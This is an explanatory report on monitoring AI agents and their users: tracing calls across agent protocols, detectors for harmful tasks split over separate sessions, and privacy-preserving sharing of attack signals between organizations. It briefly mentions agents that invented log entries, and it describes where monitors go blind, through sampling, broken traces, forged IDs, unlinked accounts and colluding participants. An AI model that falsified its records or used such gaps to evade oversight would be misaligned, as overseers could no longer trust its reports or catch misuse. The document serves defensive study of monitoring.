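A2A, the protocol between agents, had reached version 1.0.0 by April 2026. According to its documentation from June 2025, agents "should" take part in distributed tracing and pass on the W3C headers. In technical standards, "should" is a strong recommendation that a developer may decline for good reason. AG2, a framework for building agents, can automatically add the header to each outgoing A2A request and read it on arrival.

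The header only carries the context forward, so the buyer still wouldn't receive spans 06 to 08. Google's *A2A Extensions*, published in September 2025, describes an optional addition that lets an agent send back a list of the tools and other agents it used, which the caller can nest inside its own trace. The supplier would have to agree to disclose those steps.

### What complete traces add

Complete traces can show differences between agents that don't show up in their final answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, 2026) tested the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in nine *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and working loop. They used 23 benchmarks and recorded each run as OpenTelemetry-style spans. Ordinary programs calculated measures such as time, cost and number of steps from these records, and a language model judged qualities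 such as reasoning and tool use.

Average correctness across the benchmarks ranged from about 0.42 in the worst harness to 0.77 in the best. Wang and colleagues call that difference limited, but it would matter a lot to most buyers. Planning, tool use and efficiency varied much more. No combination of model and harness was best at everything.

The conditions were close to ideal for tracing because each agent ran in a closed environment that the researchers controlled, recording was automatic, and all the records went to one server. The scores compare harnesses, so they don't measure how many actions the traces missed or how reliably an investigator could find the step that caused a failure.

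Finding that step can be difficult even in a complete tree. A parent link shows which operation started another, but not which one caused the error. If the stock tool returns a wrong figure in span 04, the purchasing agent may order too many bearings in span 05, even though span 04 isn't its parent. Sigelman and colleagues had a similar problem with delays. Dapper could usually locate the slow part of a system, but a request might be slow only because it was queued behind others.

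### Where the links stop

A supplier may also break the trace on purpose. W3C allows a service to restart a trace under a new ID, because a shared ID lets another company connect requests and draw conclusions about who sent them. W3C considers this risk more theoretical than practical and asks services to restart traces as rarely as they can. The supplier can instead continue the trace and keep its spans private. The A2A specification describes agents that work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work, so private spans are normal.

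In either case, the buyer's tree ends at span 05. A restart loses less information if the supplier logs the old ID beside the new one. The buyer can then ask about a single trace ID, and the supplier can find the matching purchase without opening the rest of its log.

However, a matching ID doesn't prove that two records come from the same request, because anyone who has received a trace ID can copy it into another one. W3C warns that attackers could forge enough matching IDs to make the monitoring data unusable. MCP's client and server names are no better evidence, because each side reports its own name and the protocol doesn't verify it. The MCP specification advises against relying on these names for security.

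Sampling loses information even when everyone is honest. Sigelman and colleagues defended it by arguing that any pattern worth noticing in a busy service will occur thousands of times. That is reasonable for slow searches, but a safety monitor may be looking for something that happens once. If a system keeps one trace in 1,024, it has about a 0.1% chance of recording a single bad payment. Some 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If each agent's run had formed one trace, a system sampling at that rate would have had about an even chance of keeping none of them.

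Dapper used the trace ID to decide which requests to keep in its central store, so it kept or discarded all of a request's spans together. Separate companies have no such common rule. If three of them each independently keep one request in 100, all three will keep the same request only once in a million. The flag in traceparent is meant to coordinate their choices, but a service may ignore it because it is too busy or doesn't trust the caller.

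Some systems wait until a request finishes and keep its trace only if the request was slow or failed. This works poorly for the payment rule, because a payment released before the lorry leaves is quick and successful. For agents, keeping every trace is often better. At Dapper's average of 426 bytes a span, 10,000 agents with 1,000 spans each would produce only about 4 gigabytes. Storing the agents' prompts and outputs as well would take far more space.

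A trace can also break when work waits in a queue. tianpan.co's *Distributed Tracing Across Agent Service Boundaries* (2026) describes an orchestrator that leaves a task in a message queue for another agent. There is no HTTP request between them whose header could carry the trace context, so the second agent starts a new trace. Developers can fix this by storing the trace context in the queued message.

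Shared files are harder because the writer may not be addressing anyone. One agent saves a note while working on its own task, and an hour later another agent reads it while working on something else. The write and the read belong to separate agents' trees, with no link between them. OpenAI's agents communicated this way through their message boards. A single parent link also couldn't represent an agent that had read notes from six others.

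Dapper had a related weakness. When a storage system combined several requests into one disk write, Dapper attributed all the work to just one of them. Google could partly compensate because every request to its Bigtable database included the name of the table it used, so engineers could find all the services that depended on that table. Agent developers could likewise record which file each request uses, and also store the writer's trace ID with each version of the file. A monitor could then list everyone who read a note after its author saved it. That would show who could have been influenced, but not whether the note changed what they did.

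### Comparing records of the same call

Developers can record a call inside the agent's software, at the service that receives it, or at a *gateway*, a server that relays traffic between the two. Each position gives a different local view.

| Recording point | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The task, the model's written reasoning, the call and its parent | What the service did after accepting the call; anything the agent's software omits or falsifies |
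| Gateway | The time, destination and operation of each call that passes through | The agent's reasons, tools on the agent's own computer, calls by another route |
| Called service | What it executed and which further services it used | The wider task, and often who is really behind the request |

MCP's July release made the gateway's record easier to collect. Requests sent over the web must now include their method and tool name in HTTP headers, which a gateway can read without reading the message body. Servers reject any request whose headers and body don't match (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Without that check, an agent could label a deletion as a search, and the gateway would log it as a search.

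Differences between the services' records can reveal problems that no single record shows. Suppose the purchasing agent's log contains one payment instruction and the payment service's log contains two. If the gateway also recorded two, both came from the buyer's side. The agent's software may have repeated the request after a timeout, or another program may have used the agent's credentials. If the gateway recorded only one, the second instruction probably reached the payment service by another route, which suggests stolen credentials or a way around the gateway.

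In the opposite case, the agent's log shows a payment instruction and the service has no record of it. The request may have failed on the way, or the agent may have invented the entry, as some agents did in the July transcripts. The service may also have received the request but left it out of its log because it records only a sample. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence unless all three points keep a record of every call of that kind.

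The durations that each side records also help locate delays. If the agent waited eight seconds for a reply and the service worked for only one, the other seven passed somewhere between them. This comparison works even if the two clocks disagree about the time of day, because each side measures its duration on its own clock.

Agreement between logs is the strongest evidence when different parties keep them. The buyer runs both its agent and its gateway and could make their logs match, so a supplier in a dispute would trust the payment service's log more. Someone could still have edited that log later, and detecting this requires a tamper-evident log.

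## Detecting misuse spread over separate sessions

A trace joins the records of one request. Someone who opens a new session every day starts a new trace each time, and no parent link connects each day's trace to the last. The company that runs the model may hold complete records of every session and still check each one separately, as the buyer's monitor did with the two €9,000 orders. It doesn't need logs from other companies, but it has to decide which sessions belong together and what to look for in the combined record.

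In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how splitting a harmful task across separate sessions affects its success rate. They gave nine models two kinds of harmful task, 1,080 runs in all, and counted a run as a success if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded when the whole task came in one prompt, 26% when it came over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when it came in separate sessions. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no meaningful increase.

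### How Magnet adds up a user's sessions

Magnet, the proposed detector, uses a list of capabilities that experts write and group by type of attack. A capability here is something concrete that a session can produce, such as a working piece of code. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's output and marks each capability 1 if the session delivered it and 0 if not. This row of ones and zeros is the session's *binary vector*. Magnet ignores the user's prompts because a user can easily give a false reason for a request, while the output shows what the user obtained.

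Magnet then combines all of one user's vectors with a *bitwise OR*, in which each position is 1 if any session has a 1 there. It raises an alert when the combined vector covers a set fraction of any category's requirements.

Suppose a provider wanted to detect people planning a surprise party. The category has four components, and the alert threshold is 75%, or three of the four.

| Session | Guest list | Venue booking | Cake order | Invitation |
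|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday (help with a tax form) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined with OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No single session has more than two components, so a monitor that applied the same threshold to each session would report nothing. The combined vector reaches three on Friday, which triggers the alert. The tax session, the second guest list and the order of the sessions don't affect the result. Because order doesn't matter, Magnet avoids the clock problems of the cross-chain monitor.

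The OR also doesn't record amounts or which project each component belonged to. Two orders of €9,000 would look the same as one. A caterer who orders a cake for one client, books a venue for another and writes invitations for a third would trigger the alert without planning a surprise party.

Because a 1 never turns back into a 0, such coincidences build up over time. If each session of an innocent user has an independent 1% chance of producing each component, the chance of reaching three components is about 0.3% after 10 sessions and 53% after 100. The provider could let old entries expire, but would then miss some slow misuse.

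### The test on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors. The per-session detector judges each session alone. The compression detector searches all of a user's sessions for the 20 messages that most resemble descriptions of the attacks, then gives one verdict on them. All three used the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the same list of capabilities.

*Recall* is the share of attacks that a detector finds, *precision* is the share of its alerts that are correct, and *F1* is an average of the two that stays low if either is low. Isak and Dressman report percentages for a balanced set of scenarios. The table's counts and Magnet's precision follow from those percentages if 168 scenarios were attacks and 168 were not.

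| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Looking across sessions caught about 50 more attacks. Magnet caught five more than compression, with one fewer false alarm, but that difference could easily disappear with another sample of scenarios. The test is therefore much stronger evidence for combining sessions than for Magnet's method of combining them.

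The researchers also mixed growing numbers of harmless sessions into the attacks. Their introduction says this weakens the compression detector, but in their results all three detectors stayed fairly stable. Magnet's stability follows almost entirely from its design, because an extra session can't remove a component. The experiment added sessions to attacks, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an innocent user with a long history, such as the caterer, would cause.

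False alarms matter more outside the test, where misuse is rare. If 100 of a million users were misusing the service, then at the rates in the table Magnet would find 75 of them and also flag about 35,700 other people, so roughly one alert in 480 would be correct. The real share of correct alerts might be higher, because the scenarios without a successful attack included failed attacks as well as ordinary chats, and failed attacks probably set off more alerts than normal use does. An operator could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but would then miss more attacks.

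Magnet is also limited by its expert-written list, because it can detect only attacks that someone has already broken down into components. Isak and Dressman compare it to security software that recognizes known signatures. Their experiments covered two kinds of harm that the experts knew about when they wrote the list, so the scores don't measure performance on attacks that nobody thought to include.

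In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built an earlier detector that kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and judged them together. They measured it by *AUC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Judging prompts together raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task. False alarms could still rise sharply when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's traffic.

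*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, by Azarafrooz (2026), whose work inspired the compression detector, reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 26 attacks that looked mostly harmless session by session and 14 harmless scenarios chosen to resemble attacks. When the model judged each session separately, it found 14 of the attacks and wrongly flagged nine of the harmless scenarios. With the full history it found 13 and wrongly flagged seven, and with only the 50 highest-ranked messages it found 19 and wrongly flagged three. Although the full history fitted easily within the model's limits, the model found no more attacks by reading all of it than by judging each session separately. These samples are very small, but they suggest that choosing what the model reads can matter as much as collecting it.

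### The deployer's control and the monitor's view

A provider can combine only the records it can reach. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formalizes this by defining a monitor in terms of its local view, its *cadence* (the points at which it gives a score), and the function that turns the view into a score.

When several agents work together, each has its own trace, and a message one agent sends appears in the recipient's trace as a message received. If one deployer controls all the agents, the monitor can cover every trace, merged in chronological order. If the deployer controls only some, the monitor has to treat the rest as outside parties and receives only the messages exchanged with them. In the bearing purchase, the buyer could merge its own two agents' traces but not the supplier's. Pramod and colleagues recommend watching the orchestrator's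 trace because it contains every request the orchestrator sent.

The tests covered only single agents, using about 6,200 simulated traces and 17 monitor configurations. The traces contain two threats: a user who divides a harmful task over several requests, and *prompt injection*, in which data that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. Each harmful trace has a *harm window*, which runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until the action that completes the goal, and an alert inside this window counts as timely.

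The table gives results with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. The detection figures allow false alarms on at most 10% of harmless traces.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided task: AUC | Detected | Detected in the window | Injection: AUC | Detected | Detected in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| The conversation so far; the purpose of the requests | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | None within the limit | None within the limit |
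| The conversation so far; the agent's action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | Over 99% | 95% |

Giving the monitor the conversation so far raised detection of divided tasks from 78% to 94%. Judging the agent's actions worked for both divided tasks and injections, while judging the purpose of the requests was close to guessing on injections. This fits Isak and Dressman's decision to read outputs and ignore prompts.

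Timing was much worse. Even the best monitor for divided tasks, which first picks out relevant quotations and then scores them, gave a timely first alert in only 50% of cases. Most of the mistimed alerts came too early. An early alert can prevent harm, but it can also stop an agent that has so far done only preparatory work. On most models, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step.

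Gemma 4 also wrote the agents' side of these conversations and simulated their tools, though the researchers repeated the main comparisons with other models as monitors. They set the alert thresholds using the same traces they used for scoring. When they set the thresholds using separate traces, the share of timely alerts on divided tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

### A limit that no detector can beat

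A better model can't always make up for a narrow view. Let x stand for everything a monitor records about one session. Let h(x) be the probability that a harmful session produces the record x, and o(x) the probability that an ordinary session does. A detector raises an alert on x with some probability a(x), between 0 and 1. Its *true positive rate* (TPR), the same thing as recall, is the sum of a(x)h(x) over all possible records. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the sum of a(x)o(x). Subtracting one from the other gives:

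TPR − FPR = Σ a(x) [h(x) − o(x)]

The sum is largest when the detector always raises an alert on records that are more probable in harmful sessions, and never on the others. It then equals the total of all the positive differences between h and o. That total is the *total variation distance* (TV) between harmful and ordinary traffic, which is 0 if the two look identical in this view and 1 if they never produce the same record. Every detector with this view therefore satisfies:

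TPR − FPR ≤ TV

If the total variation distance between the distributions of harmful and ordinary sessions is 2%, and the operator tolerates false alarms on 1% of ordinary sessions, the detector can find at most 3% of harmful ones. To find half of them, it would have to flag at least 48% of ordinary sessions. More training can't get the detector past these limits, because the distance depends only on the traffic.

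Linking sessions helps because x becomes a user's whole history instead of a single session. Suppose every innocent user in the party example works on one component, chosen at random, for four sessions, as a baker might ask about cakes each time. Every party planner covers all four components in random order. In any one session, each component has a probability of one quarter in both groups, so TV is 0 and no detector can do better than guessing. When each user's four sessions are linked, the two groups never produce the same history. TV is then 1, and a program can separate the groups without error by counting the different components in each history.

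Real traffic falls between these extremes, and a provider can't calculate TV without knowing what harmful traffic looks like. The bound is also only a ceiling, and a weak detector may fall well short of it. Hu and Wang (2026) found in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that a wider view helps only if the monitor can interpret the combined object.

### Which sessions belong to the same person?

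Magnet's scores depend on a stable user ID. Isak and Dressman assume that each person has one account and leave other cases to future work. If a provider files a session under the wrong ID, the components from that session are missing from the correct user's total. When people share an account, they also share one vector, which causes false alarms. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that request records alone cannot show whether unlinked accounts pool their answers.

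Providers often can't link sessions as reliably as Isak and Dressman assume. When a company builds a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI can identify the company's account but not necessarily the people using the product. OpenAI therefore asks developers to send a *safety identifier* with each request, such as a hash of the user's email address. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, these identifiers are recommended but not required, and they don't carry over between APIs or sessions unless the developer sends them again.

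For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests using a session ID, which can't connect one visit to the next. OpenAI also reminds developers that blocking a user works only if that user can't open a new account. How well sessions can be linked to one user therefore depends on the developer, whose customers may not want closer tracking.

### What longer histories and identity checks cost

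In Isak and Dressman's test, combining sessions raised recall by 30 percentage points. To get that benefit, a provider has to keep and analyze the histories of all its users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over user interactions. Business users' histories may contain trade secrets or their own customers' data.

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping data from its most capable Claude models for 30 days, including data from customers whose contracts had promised no retention. Anthropic explained that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months later, after businesses objected, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models.

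Both Anthropic and OpenAI have looked for ways to monitor use without holding the data. OpenAI announced a system that checks for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* describes a plan in which the history stays on infrastructure the customer controls and Anthropic supplies the monitoring software. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy that has applied to Claude Mythos 5.2 since November 9, still calls for safeguards that work over a retained window of usage data. Under the plan, the customer would hold that data and Anthropic would have to trust the customer to keep it complete, which is a poor arrangement if the customer is misusing the model.

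Magnet's design suggests a compromise that stores less data. Once the model has marked a session, the provider needs only the vector to calculate later alerts, so it could delete the conversation early and keep a few dozen bits for longer. But a reviewer couldn't confirm an alert from the vector alone, and experts couldn't apply a new category to deleted conversations. The vector is also sensitive, since it lists which potentially dangerous things a person has obtained. Giving it an expiry date would reduce both the privacy risk and the caterer's problem of accumulating coincidences.

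Identity checks require more of each user. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company requires them for a few use cases. A user needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data and uses it only to confirm who someone is and to meet legal and safety obligations. The checks still exclude people without accepted documents and create another store of sensitive records. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that users objected.

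An identity check makes it harder for one person to hold several accounts that look unrelated. It can't reveal that two verified people are sharing answers, or what someone does with another company's model. Providers would have to exchange alerts to detect the latter. None of these experiments measured how much identity checks improve detection, since Isak and Dressman's scores already assume one ID per person. The evidence strongly supports linking sessions within an existing account, provided the company limits how long it keeps them. There is much weaker support for demanding a passport from every user, though such checks are easier to justify for the few capabilities where a single missed case could do great harm.

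## Matching alerts between organizations without sharing logs

To detect misuse that spans several providers, the providers would have to compare records that they normally keep from each other. *Private matching* is a computation that finds entries common to several parties' records without revealing the rest. A protocol for Canadian research institutions does this for internet addresses. BinaryShield, a system for comparing suspicious prompts, instead sends a disguised version of each prompt to every participant, and it can match prompts that are similar but not identical.

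### From a suspicious prompt to a fingerprint

Large companies often run several language-model services, such as a business assistant, a consumer chatbot and a coding agent. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, point out that privacy rules can stop these services from sharing users' prompts even when one company owns them all. If staff find a prompt injection in the business assistant, they can't send its text to the chatbot team, and the same attack may go unnoticed there for months. Gill and colleagues work at Microsoft, and two of them also built Magnet. BinaryShield converts the prompt into a form that the services can compare:

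1. A program replaces personal details with placeholders, so "John Smith" becomes "[PERSON]".
2. A language model turns the redacted text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the main tests the list has 768 numbers.
3. Each positive number becomes 1 and every other number becomes 0.
4. The program flips some of these bits at random and sends the result, the *fingerprint*, to the other services.
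5. Each service compares it with fingerprints of its own logged prompts by *Hamming distance*, the number of positions where two fingerprints differ. A distance at or below a set threshold counts as a match, and the service reports back only how many matches it found.

The random flips follow a method called *randomized response*. The program keeps each bit with probability p and flips it otherwise, where

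p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

A higher α means less noise. With α = 2, which Gill and colleagues used in most tests, p is 0.88, so about one bit in eight flips.

The table below follows the first eight positions of two prompts with the same attack in different words. The embedding values are invented.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant: embedding | 0.12 | −0.40 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.31 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0.22 |
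| Assistant: signs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Assistant: after noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Chatbot: embedding | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.01 | −0.11 | 0.27 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| Chatbot: signs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chatbot: after noise | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before the noise, the two rows of signs differ only in position 3. After it, they differ in positions 2, 3 and 6, so the Hamming distance is 3.

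A 768-bit fingerprint is long enough to tell noise from a real difference, while eight bits are too few. At α = 2, the noise flips about 92 bits of each fingerprint, so two noisy copies of the same prompt differ in about 161 places. If the signs of two prompts differ in 150 places before noise, the expected distance afterward is about 248. Two random fingerprints differ in about 384 places, half the total. When Gill and colleagues replaced ten words in each attack with synonyms, the best threshold was 276, which comfortably separates distances of 161 and 248 from the random distance of 384.

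### How well the fingerprints match

Gill and colleagues tested BinaryShield on pairs made up of a real attack prompt and GPT-4o's rewording of it, along with an equal number of pairs of unrelated harmless prompts. They compared it with SimHash, an older fingerprinting method that depends on wording. Both methods were nearly perfect when GPT-4o changed only a few words. When it paraphrased the whole prompt, BinaryShield's F1 score was 0.94 and SimHash's was 0.77.

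| α | Chance that a bit flips | Expected flips out of 768 | F1 on paraphrased attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 336 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 27% | 207 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 140 | 0.90 |
| 2.0 | 12% | 92 | 0.94 |
| 3.0 | 5% | 36 | 0.95 |

The researchers hid attacks in a log of 100,000 mostly harmless prompts and searched for each one. They used longer fingerprints from an OpenAI embedding model, again with α = 2. The right prompt came first in 79.2% of searches and among the first five in 92.9%. Searching with full embeddings, which offer no privacy protection, raised these figures to 85.3% and 96.5%. Noise hurt matching more in a large log than in the balanced test. At α = 1, the right prompt came first in only 44% of searches of a 50,000-prompt log.

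Fingerprints also speed up searching, because a computer can compare bits much faster than long lists of decimals. Checking 968 attacks against the 100,000 prompts took 0.38 seconds with fingerprints and 14.52 seconds with full embeddings. The fingerprints took up one sixty-fourth as much space as the embeddings, though it would have been one thirty-second if the embeddings had used the more common 32-bit numbers.

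As with Magnet, false matches are a bigger problem in real traffic than in a balanced test. With a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.95 on paraphrased attacks, BinaryShield wrongly matched about 8% of the harmless pairs. At that rate, checking a fingerprint against 100,000 unrelated prompts would produce roughly 8,000 false matches. Operators would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more paraphrases. Gill and colleagues suggest that an analyst could instead examine the three to five closest candidates. That is manageable for one alert, but a search returns candidates even when the log contains no attack.

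### What the noise protects

Gill and colleagues argue that the noise makes it practically impossible to reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint. But they didn't test any reconstruction attacks, and earlier research has recovered text from ordinary embeddings. Keeping only the signs and flipping some of them should make recovery harder, but the experiments don't show by how much.

The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it appears, because α limits only what an observer can learn from a single bit. At α = 2, one bit can change the odds between two possible prompts by a factor of up to 7.4. These factors multiply over all the bits where the two prompts' signs differ, which may be several hundred. A recipient who guesses a prompt can therefore check the guess by running it through the first three steps. The result will differ from the fingerprint in about 92 places if the guess is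 right and in about 384 if it is unrelated to the real prompt. More noise would make guesses harder to check, but would also make real matches harder to find.

This may be acceptable between two services of one company, the setting Gill and colleagues mainly consider. They also describe a cloud provider using fingerprints to connect attacks on two customers. Rival AI developers would take a greater risk, since a recipient could test whether a competitor's customer had sent a particular text.

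### An address that two of three institutions saw

CANARIE provides network connections to more than 700 Canadian research and educational institutions, and 106 of them take part in its intrusion-detection program. The program uses a rule, proposed by Saif Zabarah and colleagues, that treats an outside internet address as malicious if it connects to at least a certain number of institutions within a set period. The rule's recall was 95%. To apply it, CANARIE collects the institutions' connection logs in readable form, including the addresses of people who have done nothing wrong.

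*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a way to apply the rule without sharing readable logs. It relies on *secret sharing*, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting a number into shares. A set number of shares, called the threshold, is enough to recover the original number, and fewer shares reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of two, the shares are points on a straight line, and any two of them determine the line. One share isn't enough because many lines pass through a single point.

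Suppose three institutions want to find addresses that at least two of them have seen. They share a secret key and keep it from the *aggregator*, the party that combines their data. From the key and an address, each institution calculates the slope of a line that starts at zero, so the same address always gives the same slope. Institution 1 then sends the height of its line at position 1, institution 2 at position 2, and institution 3 at position 3. They send only the remainder of each height after dividing by a prime number, which is 101 in this example and has 19 digits in the real protocol.

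| Institution | Address it saw | Slope | Share it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203.0.113.7 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 198.51.100.9 | 17 | 34 |
| 3 | 203.0.113.7 | 40 | 19 (the remainder of 120) |

The aggregator receives only 40, 34 and 19. For each pair of institutions, it checks whether a line through both points also passes through zero. To do this, it multiplies each share by the other institution's number and subtracts one result from the other. A multiple of 101 means a match:

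- Institutions 1 and 3: 3 × 40 − 1 × 19 = 101, a match.
- Institutions 1 and 2: 2 × 40 − 1 × 34 = 46, no match.
- Institutions 2 and 3: 3 × 34 − 2 × 19 = 64, no match.

The aggregator tells institutions 1 and 3 which of their entries matched, and they look up the address in their own records. The aggregator learns that these two institutions have an address in common, but not which address. Institution 2 learns nothing about 203.0.113.7, and no one else learns about 198.51.100.9. Arpaci and colleagues expect institutions to pass on confirmed threats afterwards through an ordinary threat-sharing platform.

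### A week of Canadian network logs

The real protocol has to match long lists of shares that all look random. With 33 institutions, about 144,000 addresses each and a threshold of three, the aggregator would have to try about 16 quintillion combinations. Arpaci and colleagues avoid most of this work by having each institution use the secret key to assign every address to a slot in a table. The same address gets the same slot at every institution, so the aggregator only has to combine shares from matching slots. If two addresses are assigned the same slot, only one goes in, so each institution makes 20 tables with different assignments, which brings the chance of missing a given match below one in a trillion. Institutions fill the empty slots with random numbers to hide how many addresses share a slot. With these tables, the aggregator makes about 47 billion checks.

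The researchers tested the protocol on logs from 54 institutions for the week of November 1–8, 2023, when the CANARIE program collected about 8 billion records a day. They processed the data in hourly batches with a threshold of three. On average, 33 institutions took part in each batch, and combining their shares took 170 seconds on a server with 80 processor cores. The slowest batch, with 40 institutions and up to 220,011 addresses from each, took 438 seconds. The previous best method would have taken several days for an average batch.

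These times cover only the aggregator's work, and the researchers found that creating the shares had become the slower stage. The aggregator's computing time also rises steeply with membership, because it checks every group of three institutions. If all 106 took part, there would be about 35 times as many groups as with 33. An average hour of data would then take about 100 minutes on the same server, so CANARIE would need more computing power to keep up. Speed matters because over 40% of attacks on institutions spread to a second one within an hour, according to a security company's analysis that Arpaci and colleagues cite.

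### The same item, or pieces of one plan

Private matching would have suited the identifiers that connected OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026. If both companies had already listed those identifiers, they could have found the overlap without exchanging readable logs. Matching couldn't have revealed anything in files that OpenAI hadn't yet examined.

Neither BinaryShield nor the Canadian protocol can connect different items that matter only in combination. An attacker who uses a new address for every university stays below the threshold at all of them. Someone who splits a harmful task between two AI providers may send them prompts with nothing in common. Magnet can combine such pieces within one account, but to do the same, two providers would first need evidence that their accounts belonged to the same person.

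*Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators* (Röder, Babu and Schleif, 2026) describes FedIoC, a system meant to connect organizations that hold different clues to the same attack campaign. Each organization trains a copy of a shared attack detector on its own data and sends only the changes in the detector to a central server. The server groups organizations whose changes are similar, on the theory that they face the same attackers.

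The researchers split real traffic from 13 botnets, networks of hijacked computers, among ten simulated organizations, each of which saw parts of three to five botnets' traffic. The server could group organizations that shared campaigns, but mainly because their data differed in ways that showed up in ordinary training. Röder and colleagues say that using information about specific threats to improve on this is an open problem. FedIoC also requires the server to see each organization's changes separately, which rules out *secure aggregation*, the standard defense against reconstructing private data from those changes.

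### False reports, small groups and collusion

The Canadian protocol's security proofs assume that all participants are *semi-honest*, meaning they follow the protocol but may study the messages they receive for extra information. BinaryShield assumes that attackers are outsiders who can only send prompts. Companies that compete or distrust one another may need stronger protection.

A participant can lie about what it saw. In the three-institution example, institution 2 could add 203.0.113.7 to its list and learn from the match that someone else had seen that address. Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that such *input substitution* remains possible even in protocols that force everyone to follow the rules, because those protocols can't check whether an entry is true. Raising the threshold to three makes this harder, since two institutions would have to add the address and compare results.

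Dishonest institutions can use the same trick to make an innocent address look malicious. With a threshold of three, two of them need only one real connection between the address and a third institution. Honest reports can also get a harmless address flagged, because a search engine's crawler may contact dozens of universities in an hour. The rule's 95% recall doesn't measure how often it flags harmless visitors. Arpaci and colleagues recommend estimating the severity of each match before acting on it.

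A false alert in BinaryShield could affect other services because they all receive the fingerprint. If a detector mistakes a common harmless request for an attack, the other services will find many matches and may respond to all of them. The design includes details such as the tools and region involved, which could help analysts discard coincidental matches, but Gill and colleagues had no public data to test this. If a detector misses an attack, its service sends no fingerprint. In one of the team's tests, Microsoft's attack filter and a small language model together detected about 80% of the original attacks.

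In a small group, even a correct match can reveal who else saw the address. With two participants, each knows it was the other. With three and a threshold of two, each participant with a match has only two candidates. Anonymity can also hinder investigators, who often need to know whom to call. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) presents protocols that deliberately reveal which parties hold each matching item.

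The most serious weakness in the faster version of the Canadian protocol is that an institution could collude with the aggregator. If one institution gives the aggregator the secret key, the aggregator can calculate the shares for all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look them up in every institution's tables. This would expose nearly every IPv4 address on every list. Arpaci and colleagues consider this version suitable where a neutral party such as CANARIE can act as aggregator.

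Their alternative divides the key among several *key holders*, who help each institution calculate its shares without learning its addresses. This protects the lists as long as at least one key holder doesn't collude with the aggregator, so a participant can safely act as the aggregator. However, creating the shares takes roughly ten times as long. The faster of Yang and colleagues' two protocols needs no key holders, but it resists collusion only if the number of colluding participants is at least two below the threshold, so with a threshold of three it fails if two collude. The slower one protects an honest participant even if all the others collude, but still only if they follow the protocol.

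### What AI developers exchange today

The main channel between AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*: flaws in models, such as *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); threats, including suspected attackers and technical signs of their activity; and dangerous capabilities.

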